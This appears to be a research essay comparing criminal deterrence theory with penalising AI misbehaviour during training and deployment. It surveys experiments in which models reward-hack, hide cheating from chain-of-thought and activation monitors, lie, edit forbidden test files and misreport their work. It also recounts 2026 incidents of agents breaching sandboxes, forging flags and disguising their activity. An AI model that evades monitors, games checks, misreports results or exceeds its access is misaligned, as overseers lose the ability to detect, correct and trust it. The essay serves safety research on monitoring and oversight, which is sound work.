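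Finally, the law against murder threatens even people who have never considered it, but training can penalise only what a system actually tries. If a model misbehaves in some way once in 10,000 tasks and the detector catches 10% of cases, the developer needs to run about 100,000 tasks to penalise that misbehaviour once. Training never directly penalises misbehaviour that depends on circumstances that don't arise there, such as access to real bank accounts, though penalties for similar acts may carry over to it.

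Misbehaviour that a model never tries also earns no reward, so training doesn't directly strengthen it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, three unrelated kinds of model gave the same characteristic wrong answers before any training, and the faulty graders then rewarded those answers. A developer can therefore find some likely problems by sampling a model's behaviour before training.

### Which explanations of human behaviour carry over

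The best-supported reason why long prison sentences deter so little is that people discount the future, so a distant tenth year in prison counts for little. Training has no obvious equivalent. A penalty of 10 on an attempt counts ten times as much as a penalty of 1, at least before any rescaling. Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount later rewards, but the designer chooses the rate. A steep discount would weaken the penalty for an early mistake that the detector flags only at the end of a long task.

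Stigma doesn't obviously carry over to training either. In *The Paradoxical Impact of Criminal Sanctions*, Ekland-Olson, Lieb and Zurcher (1984) followed drug dealers in Texas for six years and interviewed 19 of them at length. The dealers' fear of punishment depended largely on what it would do to their relationships. One former college football player said he never really thought about jail early on, but worried about being caught while he still had "straight" friends to lose. Dealers with weaker ties to law-abiding people were less afraid. A system in training has no friends or job to lose, so the penalty is whatever number the developer sets.

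Certainty can still matter more than severity in training, though not for psychological reasons. Rescaling shrinks large penalties but doesn't change the detection rate, and false alarms reduce the benefit of a larger penalty.

The analysis of enforcement errors applies directly to training, since the arithmetic is the same for a court and a detector. Substitution also occurs in both settings. Some thieves in Buenos Aires may have moved to unguarded streets, and training moves a model to whichever form of misbehaviour still earns reward. Stigler's point about marginal deterrence applies as well. If a developer gives the same penalty for exploiting a flaw in the tests and for deleting the tests, and both earn the same reward, training does not tend to favour the lesser offence.

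### Offenders who change how they offend

Criminologists have studied how offenders continue to commit the same crime but make it harder to detect, a form of substitution they call restrictive deterrence. Ekland-Olson and colleagues quote Jack Gibbs's original 1975 definition, "a reduction in the frequency of offenses", which includes tactics for evading detection that have this effect. For *Crack Dealers' Apprehension Avoidance Techniques* (1996), Jacobs interviewed 40 street-level dealers in a Midwestern American city, who chose their positions on the street carefully, hid their drugs and controlled how they made each sale. Jacobs objected that most deterrence research treats offenders as passive, as if they escaped punishment only because the police were ineffective.

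Police tactics changed how the Texan dealers worked. During the six-year study, the state increased its narcotics agents from about 25 to 112 and its spending on drug evidence and surveillance, mostly undercover purchases, from just under $50,000 to just under $300,000. At first, undercover officers could walk into crowded houses where people didn't know each other. Dealers learned to turn away strangers and nervous buyers, and those who lasted traded within a small circle. The study found that fear made dealing less frequent but also drew the remaining dealers further into a criminal way of life.

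*Advancing restrictive deterrence* (Moeller, Copes and Hochstetler, 2016) combined the results of interview studies like these. It concludes that offenders may commit fewer or less serious crimes, or change when, where or how they commit them. It also concludes that the reductions are partly offset, because offenders join closer criminal networks and grow bolder as they come to believe their precautions work. Interviews with active offenders can't show how large the net effect is, since people who gave up crime are usually missing from the sample.

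The switch from visible to hidden hacking resembles the dealer's caution, with two differences. A dealer who turns away strangers loses sales, so his caution reduces crime even if he keeps dealing. In the worked example, the hidden hack earns as much reward as the visible one, so the amount of hacking need not fall, and on Gibbs's definition that would not count as deterrence. The dealer also knows that he is avoiding the police, whereas a model may become harder to catch simply because the detector missed some of its random variations and training then reinforced them.

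### Deterrence as an answer to harm by AI agents

The legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue in *‘Hard AI Crime’* that Becker's theory suits certain AI agents better than it suits people. Their example is a trading agent that is told to maximise profit and discovers spoofing, the practice of placing large orders intending to cancel them, which would be a crime if a person did it. If nobody who built or used the agent intended or could have foreseen the spoofing, criminal law has no one to punish, since the agent itself lacks the moral capacities that blame requires. They propose a separate system in which the law attaches a sanction to the conduct and the agent counts that sanction as a cost.

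In their example, manipulation earns the agent 10 units if undetected and 8 if the authorities detect it, because detection harms its reputation. Honest trading earns 2. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation earns 9.6 on average, so the agent manipulates. A sanction of 100 lowers that average to −10.4, and the agent trades honestly. Any sanction above 38 would be enough.

They reply to three objections to Becker's theory:

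- People often miscalculate, but developers design these agents to choose the action with the highest expected utility.
- Punishing people only to deter crime treats them as tools, but in their view these agents have no moral rights.
- The law should persuade people as well as threaten them, but agents of this kind do not respond to moral reasons.

They still want to limit the sanction, because an emergency may justify breaking a rule and only a finite sanction allows for that. The authorities may also blame an agent that did nothing wrong, the same risk that leads Polinsky and Shavell to favour lower fines.

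An alternative is to build an agent that treats the law as a set of prohibitions. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that this is feasible, but think a single cost calculation may be simpler to build than a calculation plus a separate module for legal rules. Treating sanctions as costs also suits civil law, under which it can be better for a factory to pollute and pay compensation than to close. These arguments are less convincing for market manipulation, which Nerantzi and Sartor want to prevent completely. A developer who can reliably make an agent count sanctions as costs can probably also make it follow a ban, and a ban doesn't depend on anyone detecting the offence. Nerantzi and Sartor allow for a mixed design, with absolute bans on the gravest crimes and costs for the rest.

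A research project at the Max Planck Institute in Germany is pursuing a similar idea, an "AI deterrence formula" that developers would build into agents. Only people who failed to include such a mechanism, or who carelessly delegated decisions to an agent, could be punished.

The agent in Nerantzi and Sartor's model anticipates the sanction, so the sanction is a threat rather than a training penalty. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledged in 2024 that such agents were still rare. Developers shape language models largely through training and can't simply write a sanction of 100 into a utility function, so in practice the sanction may have to be a training penalty.

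Their model also assumes that the agent can predict the chance of detection but can't influence it. Suppose the trading agent finds a subtler way to manipulate the market that earns the same profit, and the authorities detect it only 2% of the time. Even with the sanction of 100, this manipulation is worth 7.96 on average, far more than honest trading. The sanction would have to exceed 398 to deter it.

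In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) also object that a training penalty, if it is the only available sanction, may teach evasion unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from those they monitor. They cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made the reasoning less revealing while the misbehaviour continued. They compare this to restrictive deterrence but don't claim that the two have the same cause.

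To follow this advice, a developer might use one detector to set penalties and a second that never affects the reward. If training teaches a model to evade the first, the second may still flag the misbehaviour. This safeguard is weaker if both detectors look for the same signs, because misbehaviour that evades one will probably evade the other.

Lemieux and Abouzeid also examined 18 incidents disclosed in 2026 in which AI agents broke rules. They found nothing that matches classical deterrence, which requires offenders to anticipate a sanction. This is weak evidence against Nerantzi and Sartor, because a threat that worked would have prevented the incident, and Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that they studied only disclosed violations. Their observation that the agent itself loses nothing matters more. The losses fall on the developer, its partners and the victims, so a fine can influence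 an agent only if someone has designed or trained the agent to take fines into account.

They put more weight on changing the conditions in which agents work, for example by rewarding an agent that stops and reports that a task can't be done. In the hacking example, this raises the reward for honest work, c, much as better legal wages do in Becker's model. If an honest report of failure earned 0.9 instead of 0.2, the penalty needed to make the hidden hack unprofitable would fall from 8 to 1. Developers would then have to check that models don't report solvable tasks as impossible, since that would be an easy way to earn 0.9.

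## Experiments that penalise detected misbehaviour during training

Penalising detected misbehaviour during training can shift a model to misbehaviour that the detector misses. Since 2025, researchers have tested how often this happens by training a language model against a detector, then using a separate measure to check whether the model has become honest or only harder to catch.

### Penalising signs of cheating in written reasoning

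Reasoning models write out their working, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this text to detect cheating. They trained a reasoning model to repair small software projects and rewarded it when all the tests passed. The model could edit the tests, though it had been instructed not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the tests passed but at least one failed after they undid the model's changes to the tests.

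The detector was another language model, GPT-4o, which read only the model's reasoning, not its code. In a control run without a penalty, cheating rose steadily. Halfway through training, the detector caught nearly all of it because the model openly stated its plan in its reasoning.

In the penalised run, the model earned a reward only if the tests passed and the detector raised no flag. It cheated less than the control and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the detector caught fell to almost zero. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), says the penalty "doesn't stop the majority of misbehavior".

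The experiment varied neither the detection rate nor the size of the penalty, but its design suggests that detection mattered more. A flagged cheat earned nothing, the same as an honest failure, while a cheat that the detector missed earned the full reward. Once the detector missed nearly all the remaining cheating, a penalty ten times larger would have made little difference, because it would rarely have applied. The detector was also unusually easy to evade. Baker and colleagues say the model could conceal such simple cheating only because the detector never saw its actions.

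The researchers also used the detector to filter the models' solutions, rejecting flagged ones and asking for another, up to 32 times. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating among the accepted solutions began to rise quickly for the penalised model but stayed low for the control. However, midway through training the control model often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 tries.

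Early in training, the penalty increased honest solutions without increasing cheating. A developer could in principle stop training at that point, but only with a measure of cheating that doesn't depend on the detector. Baker and colleagues had one because they built the tasks so that cheating was easy to count.

### Varying the detection rate

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI came closest to testing certainty by itself. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, they fixed the rewards and varied the share of lies a detector caught. Their dataset had about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a company's finance chief asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened recently, and the assistant's records describe an incident. They mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model.

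The detector was a simple classifier that read the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers trained it on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector flagged a truthful answer, a careful reviewer cleared it, so false alarms cost money but didn't weaken the incentive to be honest.

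If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3p on average, so lying earns less than telling the truth when p is above one third. At a detection rate of 40%, a model should therefore be honest if it can't tell which lies will be caught. But if it can pick the lies the detector misses, it earns 2 from each, however high the average detection rate is.

The results fell between these predictions. Models trained with GRPO became deceptive when the detection rate was below about 70%, and then lied more than 85% of the time. One model lied in 93% of its answers at a detection rate of 57%, while another lied in only 8% at a rate of 95%. The threshold is about twice as high as the simple average predicts, which suggests that the models learned to favour lies that escaped detection.

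A high detection rate may also reduce deception because of a weakness in the training method. GRPO needs a reward for every answer a model tries, so a second model learned to predict the rewards from the labelled data. Cundy and Gleave think that at a detection rate of about 90%, undetected lies were too rare for this reward model to learn that they earned high rewards. With a more powerful reward model, deception was generally higher at the same detection rate, so better training methods might need better detectors to get the same honesty.

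Two other choices mattered:

- **How the model explores.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of letting the model try its own. Models trained this way lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, for example 15% when the detector caught 82% of lies.
- **How far the model may move.** KL regularisation is a charge for drifting away from the behaviour of a reference model, in this case an honest one. With a detection rate of about 70%, a weak charge led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. At about 90% detection, the strength of the charge mattered much less.

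Every detected lie earned −1, so the study shows that the detection rate matters but not that it matters more than the size of the penalty. The results also come from a single dataset, in which every lie directly contradicts information the model has just read.

### Varying the size of the penalty

In a later FAR.AI study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found that a larger penalty helped make models honest. They built a programming task in which models start cheating on their own by writing the expected test answers into the code. They penalised models when a deception detector, which again read activations, flagged them. Some models stayed honest. In others, either the activations or the written output changed so that the detector no longer worked.

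Training could produce honest models when both the penalty and the KL regularisation were high enough. The penalty encouraged only the changes in output. The activations changed during training with or without a penalty, so a detector that relies on them can lose accuracy even if nobody trains against it.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty over a much wider range. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on programming problems. Their detector, also called HACKTRACE, reads activations that the model computes anyway as it writes code. They compared it with a self-report probe, which reads activations after asking the model whether it answered truthfully. A solution earned 1 if it passed the visible tests, minus the detector's score (between 0 and 1) multiplied by a penalty weight. A separate language model judged whether passing solutions to unseen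 problems involved cheating. The table gives the share that did in two training set-ups, labelled A and B here.

| Penalty weight | Set-up | No penalty | HACKTRACE | Self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 82% | 81% | 53% |
| 1 | A | 82% | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | A | 82% | 3% | 4% |
| 2 | B | 85% | 2% | 16% |
| 10 | B | 85% | 5% | 4% |

The training condition explains most of this pattern. With a strong penalty, about 30% of attempts passed honestly, so honest work earned an average reward of about 0.3. The following comparisons assume that cheating always passes the visible tests and that there are no false alarms. At a penalty weight of 0.5, cheating earns 0.5 even with a perfect detector, which is more than honest work earns. At a weight of 1, honest work earns more reward only if the detector catches more than 70% of cheating. That threshold falls to 35% at a weight of 2 and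 7% at a weight of 10.

Severity therefore decided the outcome at low penalty weights. Above a weight of 2, a larger penalty still helped the self-report probe but made no clear difference to HACKTRACE. Strong penalties raised the share of attempts that passed honestly from 5–8% to 27–32%, although only 16–17% of attempts also passed a further set of hidden tests.

Detector quality mattered more as training went on. After about 300 steps at a penalty weight of 1, policies trained against HACKTRACE had stopped cheating, while policies trained against the self-report probe still cheated in 51% of their passing solutions. The prompts probably contributed to the high starting rates of cheating in this study, since they told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary".

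Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied both the penalty and the detection rate. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems, ten times for each design, and set the penalty at half, one or two times the reward for a correct solution. They raised the detection rate by making the detector flag misbehaviour more readily, which also increased false alarms.

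They combined the two changes in one measure, the average penalty divided by the other rewards a model earned in the first 20 training steps. This resembles the expected sanction relative to the gain. Runs with a higher value were less likely to end in cheating (correlation −0.65), and designs with light or infrequent penalties didn't reduce cheating at all. Because the measure combines certainty and severity, the correlation can't show which did more. Little cheating had emerged by step 20, so many of the early penalties were probably false alarms.

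Large penalties caused problems here too. When the penalty was twice the reward and rose with the detector's score, 40% of runs collapsed into producing only wrong answers, which Wong and colleagues count as a way of hacking the detector.

They also disagree with Taufeeque and colleagues about activations. In their own runs, once cheating had become common, an ordinary penalty was enough to shift the activations away from what the detector looked for. Dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift completely, although the models still cheated in ways the detector had never recognised. This suggests that the penalty contributed to the shift in their setting, though the cause may have been different in the earlier study.

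### Detectors with predictable mistakes

Wong and colleagues tested two realistic detectors, a classifier that reads activations and a large language model that reads the code. Both were accurate before training, but most training runs against them still ended in cheating. The researchers then built artificial detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Artificial detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than realistic ones that were at least as accurate.

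A model cannot learn to exploit a detector's mistakes if they are random, because every cheat faces the same chance of a penalty, as in Becker's formula. With the 90% detector, cheating earned about 0.8 on average and honest attempts about 1.25, so training favoured honesty. A realistic detector repeatedly makes mistakes on the same kinds of attempt, and a model can learn to exploit them during training.

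Jiang and colleagues trained a model at a penalty weight of 10 against a detector that looks only at which words appear in the code. By step 240, the detector's score on their accuracy measure had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. With HACKTRACE at the same weight, cheating stayed below 5%, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference.

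A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how accurate it will stay during training. Wong and colleagues tested four language models as detectors, and all did about equally well on a fixed set of examples. During training, the more capable ones lost less accuracy, and the models they supervised cheated less. In another task, writing short biographies, models could score higher by inventing facts. One detector caught 68% of the fabrication in its own training data but only about 30% of what emerged during reinforcement learning, and it barely reduced fabrication. A better language-model detector with a lower threshold for flagging cut the fabrication rate by 86 percentage points.

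Training a detector on examples of the exact cheat worked best. Wong and colleagues took the examples from three unpenalised runs, then repeated those runs with a penalty. None of the repeated runs ended in cheating, and the activations didn't shift. The detector still suppressed cheating in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training data. But the activations in these runs shifted about as much as with an ordinary detector, so a model can become harder to monitor while it behaves well.

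### Making honest work easier

Some of the strongest effects in these experiments needed no detector. Wong and colleagues replaced some of the hard programming problems with easier ones, raising the share the untrained model could solve from 20% to 49%. Without any penalty, all runs on the hard set ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easy set, where the cheating began about 70 steps later.

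Honest attempts earn more on easier problems, much as honest work does when legal wages rise, so there is less to gain from cheating. The improvement didn't come only from delay, since doubling the length of training on the easy set made little difference. But developers want models that can solve hard problems, so they also train on them, which limits how easy they can make the training.

### When the same penalty gives different results

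Chance can also affect whether a model becomes honest or hides its cheating. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct three times against each of three detectors, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) between runs with the same detector. They measured cheating with hidden tests. Without a detector, the model cheated in 98% of its final attempts.

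Two of the detectors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its answer, because cheats in this task were usually immediately available. The three runs with the first detector ended with the model cheating on 16%, 88% and 94% of attempts, and the three with the second ended at 9%, 13% and 93%. The median detector score at the end was zero in all six runs, so it didn't distinguish the run with 9% cheating from the run with 94%.

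The third detector, which read activations, had passed the same test before training as the other two, but it scored close to zero from the first recorded step. The researchers had tested it at one position in the text, but during training they applied it at another. All three of its runs ended with at least 95% cheating, much as if there had been no penalty.

These runs used very weak KL regularisation, a setting in which Taufeeque and colleagues had found cheating and evasion common. Three runs per detector are too few to rank the detectors. Whatever the ranking, a fall in flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. Hidden tests avoid this ambiguity, as road deaths did in Oregon.

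### Penalties on outputs that change the reasoning

A developer could penalise only the model's final output and not its reasoning. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jacob Drori and colleagues in which penalising outputs also made the written reasoning less revealing. Zhou and Tao cite another study, by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, in which this effect spread to tasks other than the one used in training.

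Baker and colleagues had suggested that this happens because the same network writes the reasoning and the output, so an adjustment that changes one can also change the other. Avoiding penalties on the reasoning therefore protects it less than it seems to.

A faulty reward can do similar damage without a detector. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on flawed rewards learned to exploit them, and a second model reading their reasoning often missed the cheating, which accounted for most of its errors. Replacing the second model with a stronger one raised two monitorability scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, because even a stronger model can't detect cheating that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

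### Keeping a separate signal for monitoring

The written reasoning is the obvious choice if developers reserve one signal for monitoring and never let it affect the reward. When Baker and colleagues monitored a more advanced model during its training, a detector that read both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of the instances of two widespread cheats, compared with 60% for a detector that read only the actions.

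In 2025 OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong pressure to the reasoning of their most advanced models, and to have a separate model write an acceptable summary if users need to see the reasoning. It still holds this view. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, and the company has released some of its tests for that ability.

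The rule has been hard to follow in practice. OpenAI disclosed that automatic graders had accidentally read the reasoning of some recent models during training, and presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

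Anthropic had similar accidents more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood warns that misleading reasoning could hide misbehaviour in current models, and that later models could inherit the problem if Anthropic starts their training with current models' reasoning. It also says that the safety claims in Anthropic's risk report rely little on readable reasoning, so keeping it readable was not a top priority. Losing informative reasoning would therefore weaken the two companies' safety claims to different degrees.

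Experiments with a second detector have had mixed results. In the experiment with the word-based detector, HACKTRACE, which played no part in the reward, flagged 96% of the cheating that the word-based detector had stopped catching. Wong and colleagues had a worse result with detectors that were all of the same type. Training against one language model reduced its accuracy by 43% and reduced the accuracy of three others, which had never affected the reward, by 30% to 34%.

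Cundy and Gleave found that the detector could sometimes still help. In one model that mostly lied, nearly all the answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught those answers but raised more false alarms.

A detector that is not used to set the reward can still influence training if people act on its flags. Baker and colleagues used their detector's flags to find and fix faults in OpenAI's training tasks. This fixes only the faults the detector catches, so training still rewards cheating that exploits the others. The researchers found no evidence that this made cheating harder to detect, but thought the question needed more research.

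## Experiments and incidents in which AI agents might be caught

A training penalty changes a model's internal settings. After release, those settings normally stay fixed during use, so a check can influence the model only through its input, such as an instruction announcing an audit. A released model is therefore more like a person facing a legal threat than a model in training is, because the warning works only if the model takes it into account.

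*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023) reports an early experiment in which Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulated company and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip and hid the reason from its manager. The researchers varied several features of the scenario, including the stated risk of being caught. The experiment is a weak guide to current systems because it used only one scenario and one model, which has long been superseded.

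### Coding tasks with a contradictory test

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested current models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a function for recognising palindromes had to ignore case and punctuation, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An honest solution therefore always failed one test. An attempt counted as cheating if the agent edited the test file or if its code passed the contradictory test.

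Five models did every task under six conditions, for a total of 600 attempts. The conditions combined three levels of pressure (none, repeated failure, and a threat of shutdown), each with or without a notice that a human auditor would review every file change. Ozer and Nti registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result. They later ran two more models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3, and labelled those 240 attempts exploratory.

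| Model | Cheated, no notice | Cheated, audit notice | Cheating attempts whose report clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 29% |
| Kimi K3 (exploratory) | 95% | 43% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (exploratory) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

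Across both conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. In the registered analysis, the notice cut the odds of cheating by an estimated 40%, with a p-value of 0.060. The Holm correction for testing several hypotheses raised the p-value to 0.093, so the effect was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 65% cut in the odds to a 2% increase. The result is inconclusive and does not show that such notices are useless. The Claude models never cheated, so they provide no evidence about whether the notice reduces cheating.

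The effect also varied widely across models. The notice clearly reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 but had no effect on the other three models that cheated. These comparisons were not registered or corrected for multiple testing, and each compares 60 attempts with 60 others on the same 20 tasks. If they hold up, the effect of a warning depends on the model, much as Pogarsky found that only some students could be deterred. Seven models are too few to show how common each response is.

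### What the audit notice threatened

The notice said that detection was nearly certain but mentioned no penalty. Under Becker's formula, a model that expected to be caught but not punished would have no reason to stop cheating. Ozer and Nti varied only whether the notice appeared. To compare certainty with severity, an experimenter would have to state a penalty and vary its size and the chance of an audit separately.

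DeepSeek considered detection in its written reasoning in 18% of its cheating attempts without the notice and 53% with it. For Qwen, the share rose from 17% to 62%. Neither model cheated noticeably less with the notice. In one attempt with the notice, Qwen edited the forbidden test file and reasoned that "a human auditor should understand" that the fix was necessary. The notice apparently changed the perceived risk without changing the behaviour, as Hjalmarsson also found among young men who reached the age of adult punishment.

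The models' answers about cheating were also a poor guide to what they did. Ozer and Nti gave each model 200 hypothetical dilemmas, half of them with an instruction to assume human impulses such as fear and stress. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut. Under the human-impulse instruction, it gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals and fear of detection for none, yet it was one of the two models that the notice restrained. DeepSeek and Qwen based 17 and 36 of their refusals, respectively, mainly on fear of being caught or of damage to their standing, but the notice did not restrain them. Surveys that ask people what they would do in hypothetical scenarios have the same weakness.

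### Unclear instructions

The original instructions gave the agents two conflicting goals without ranking them. After the main runs, Ozer and Nti added a short instruction that the specification took priority, that the agent should leave the contradictory test failing and explain why, and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. They ran all seven models again without the audit notice, and none cheated in 280 exploratory attempts. In the matching original conditions, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of attempts.

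This effect is much larger than that of any threat in the study, and it changes the interpretation of the earlier results. Some of the "cheating" may have been a reasonable guess about what the user wanted, since the task would be accepted only if every test passed. A model that guessed this in good faith was not committing an offence that an audit could deter.

Ambiguity explains the choice better than it explains the silence afterwards. In 97% of cheating attempts, the reasoning recognised the conflict, and in 34% it called the model's own approach a hack or cheating. Only 30% of the reports explained the conflict clearly. A model that had honestly misjudged the priority could still have told the user, as Kimi K3 usually did. (Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, made these classifications without being told which model had produced each attempt, so GPT-5.6 Sol also judged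 its own. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, the judges saw only a summary of the reasoning.)

The added instruction settled which rule came first. It also made an honest failure an acceptable result, which in Becker's terms raises the value of the lawful alternative. The study can't separate these two effects. The researchers also tested a conflict they knew about in advance, but an operator can't write an instruction for every conflict that an agent may meet.

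### Penalties in simulated markets and games

Experimenters can also penalise agents for detected misbehaviour, rather than only announce an audit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online marketplace in which language models wrote product listings and competed for buyers. Under competitive pressure, the models invented attributes such as "organic" even when instructed to be honest, with fabrication rates of 63% to 80%. The platform could not check the claims and relied on complaints, some of them mistaken. When complaints about a seller exceeded the level that honest sellers attract by accident, the platform lowered the seller's reputation, which reduced its sales.

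Buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the same lie produces fewer complaints as a seller's reputation rises. Yang and colleagues assumed that a lie was about 4.6 times less likely to be detected at the highest reputation than at the lowest. They made the penalty per excess complaint about 4.6 times larger to match, a compensated change in Becker's sense. Honest sellers kept all their sales when accidental complaints were ignored, and 89% when they were counted.

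The penalty alone barely changed how much the models fabricated. Yang and colleagues compared sellers that faced the penalty with sellers that didn't, and gave both groups a neutral note to reflect on their work at the same moments. Fabrication fell only when the researchers replaced the neutral note with an instruction to watch reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have reduced them. The instruction appeared after a fall in reputation and stayed in the seller's memory. Fabrication was then about 60 percentage points lower for the two open models that had fabricated most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed ones, than with the neutral note and no penalty.

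Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because sellers restrained themselves only when lying had lost them sales. But no group received the same note without a real loss, so the wording may explain much of the effect. In another version, a note that mentioned honesty, or that appeared in every round, made the models more honest even when lying carried no penalty. A more cautious reading is that these models did not connect lost sales with their own lies until a prompt drew their attention to the link. In a loose parallel, the French offenders in Philippe's study who missed the trial where a judge explained the law did not cut back on the crimes it covered.

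The models also calculated badly. When Yang and colleagues told them to exploit the allowance for accidental complaints, the models fabricated 47% to 77% of the attributes they added and lost their reputations, although they could have lied less and stayed just under the limit. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may calculate better, which could make them easier to deter or better at staying under the limit.

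Experiments with cooperation games give mixed results. In a public goods game, players choose how much to contribute to a common fund. Some versions let them punish those who contribute little, which tends to raise contributions among people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding punishment did not increase cooperation among language-model agents of any size. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could choose to join a group that allowed sanctions, and the best model contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 people had contributed. That model and others like it mainly rewarded contributors, whereas people mostly punished, so the models' cooperation is not good evidence of deterrence.

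A model can also appear to be deterred when it is imitating people. *Law in Silico* (2025) had language models play the inhabitants of a country and told them how the law treated certain crimes. Simulated crime rose sharply when the models were told that people rarely got in trouble, and fell to zero when they were told that serious consequences were likely. These descriptions combined the chance of punishment with its severity. The experiment also tested the models' predictions of what people would do, which they could have learned from text about crime. A model working as an agent may act differently.

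### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during a hacking test at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents used a software repository as a message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the same month, agents being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including inventing identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached real systems during exercises meant to be cut off from the internet.

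These are among the disclosures in which Lemieux and Abouzeid found no classical deterrence, though a list of violations omits any agent that a threat restrained. Only the British testers reported how many runs they did. The agents also had little to fear, since OpenAI did not monitor their reasoning during its test. It says such monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

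Some agents did respond to the possibility that someone was watching. In later experiments, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious Anthropic case, was more willing to admit possible harm if researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. After the software maintainer challenged one agent in the British tests, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. These responses, like the precautions of the Texan drug dealers, seem closer to concealment than restraint.

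Information about permission may have mattered more than the risk of detection. In one Anthropic case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but treated its ability to get in as authorisation. When researchers repeated the situation with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often. Faulty instructions don't explain every case, though, because the British institute found that agents with correct prompts sometimes behaved the same way as those with faulty ones.

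### Awareness of being tested

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects researchers to be watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. These opposite effects make any measured response to detection hard to interpret. In 12 of 20 runs of a constructed workplace scenario that Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the possibility in its reasoning that it was being tested.

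In the Anthropic case, Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation. Anthropic first took this to mean that the test set-up was mostly to blame. In September it concluded that the reasoning had been biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, so the model may have used the belief to justify continuing. A written statement that "this is only a test" is therefore weak evidence of what drove the behaviour.

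Ozer and Nti tried to measure whether models' answers to their dilemmas showed awareness of being tested, but their human and automatic coders couldn't identify it reliably, and they don't interpret the result. Their audit notice could itself have made the models suspect a test. If so, the fall in cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 may overstate the notice's effect in ordinary work, or understate it if the models thought that an audit in a test had no consequences.

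### A check that never happened

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the Hugging Face attack mathematically, and the agents' beliefs about being caught are central to the model. The test asked agents to break into practice systems and return a secret code, or flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to forge the flag for any task. But they had read in the paper describing the test that a judge would check whether each flag came from the intended kind of break-in, and many believed their record already showed they had cheated.

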